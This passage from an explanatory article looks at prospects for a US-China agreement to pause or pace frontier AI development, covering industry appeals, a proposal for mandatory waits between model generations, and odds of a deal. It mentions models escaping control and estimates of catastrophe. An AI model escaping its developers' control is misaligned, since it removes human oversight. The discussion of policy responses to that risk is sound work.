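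Tying a pause to evidence avoids negotiating a permanent limit on the speed of AI development between governments that disagree about almost everything else. But each government would have to report evidence from its own companies that could trigger a pause, and one that thought it was ahead would be tempted to interpret that evidence in its own favor. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and hopes to make cheating risky enough that compliance is the better choice.

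### Appeals from companies and their employees

People inside the AI companies have asked for more than the two governments have agreed to. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown inside companies, between companies and governments, and eventually worldwide. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him.

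Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, turns the appeal into a proposal for American law. Frontier laboratories would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and admit independent evaluators. The government could block risky training. Laboratories would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

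A laboratory that made three such jumps in a row would wait six to nine months in total, which is longer than the American lead on public tests. The plan would therefore be much easier for Washington to accept if China adopted similar waits, or if Chinese laboratories really do depend on following American ones.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain, Axios reported in December. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic could afford evaluators and legal reviews that might put a smaller competitor out of business, and a company that helps write the tests has an advantage in passing them. The waiting period is harder to explain this way, because it would most hurt whichever company had the strongest model. Congress could also change the parts that favor large companies,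 for example by applying the rules only to the very largest developers and having people the companies do not pay design the tests.

OpenAI has since proposed its own version of shared limits, based partly on how well models predict text. None of these appeals binds anyone in the United States or China. At most, they help a president argue that a limit would not be an attack on American industry.

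### How likely a deal is

Plan A puts the chance that its proposal or something like it will happen at between 5 and 20 percent, according to 80,000 Hours. Even if it did, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. Together, these estimates imply a 4 to 17 percent chance that such a deal happens and avoids catastrophe. Plan A recommends the deal despite these odds because it considers the alternatives worse.

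The critics mostly attack parts of the plan instead of giving their own percentage, but their objections suggest a figure near the bottom of the range. Friedman doubts that a president could impose the plan, or that the monitoring equipment would be ready. Others object that Beijing would not sign an agreement without a procedure for settling disputes. Recent US policy also supports the critics. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and its stated aim is still to stay ahead.

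Time is another reason for doubt. In Plan A's scenario, the two countries reach their deal in 2029. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts, and the update gives 2027 as the most likely year for the arrival of AI that can replace the best human AI researchers. New START took about a year to negotiate, even though Washington and Moscow had decades of practice and an earlier treaty to work from. If the new forecast is right, two governments that have never negotiated an AI limit would have to move at least as fast.

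A low estimate is plausible because a deal depends on several separate conditions. Suppose it needs a willing American president, a willing Chinese leadership, inspection methods that both trust, and enough support in Congress. If each condition had an even chance and they were independent, all four would be met about 6 percent of the time. For the combined chance to reach 20 percent, each would need a chance of about two in three.

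The conditions for an agreement are not independent, which is the best argument for a higher estimate. A serious accident could frighten both governments at once, persuade Congress and release money for inspection equipment. Without such an accident, the upper half of the paper's range looks too optimistic. Narrower agreements, such as common tests before release or a duty to report escaped models, are much more likely because neither country would have to give up its competitive position.
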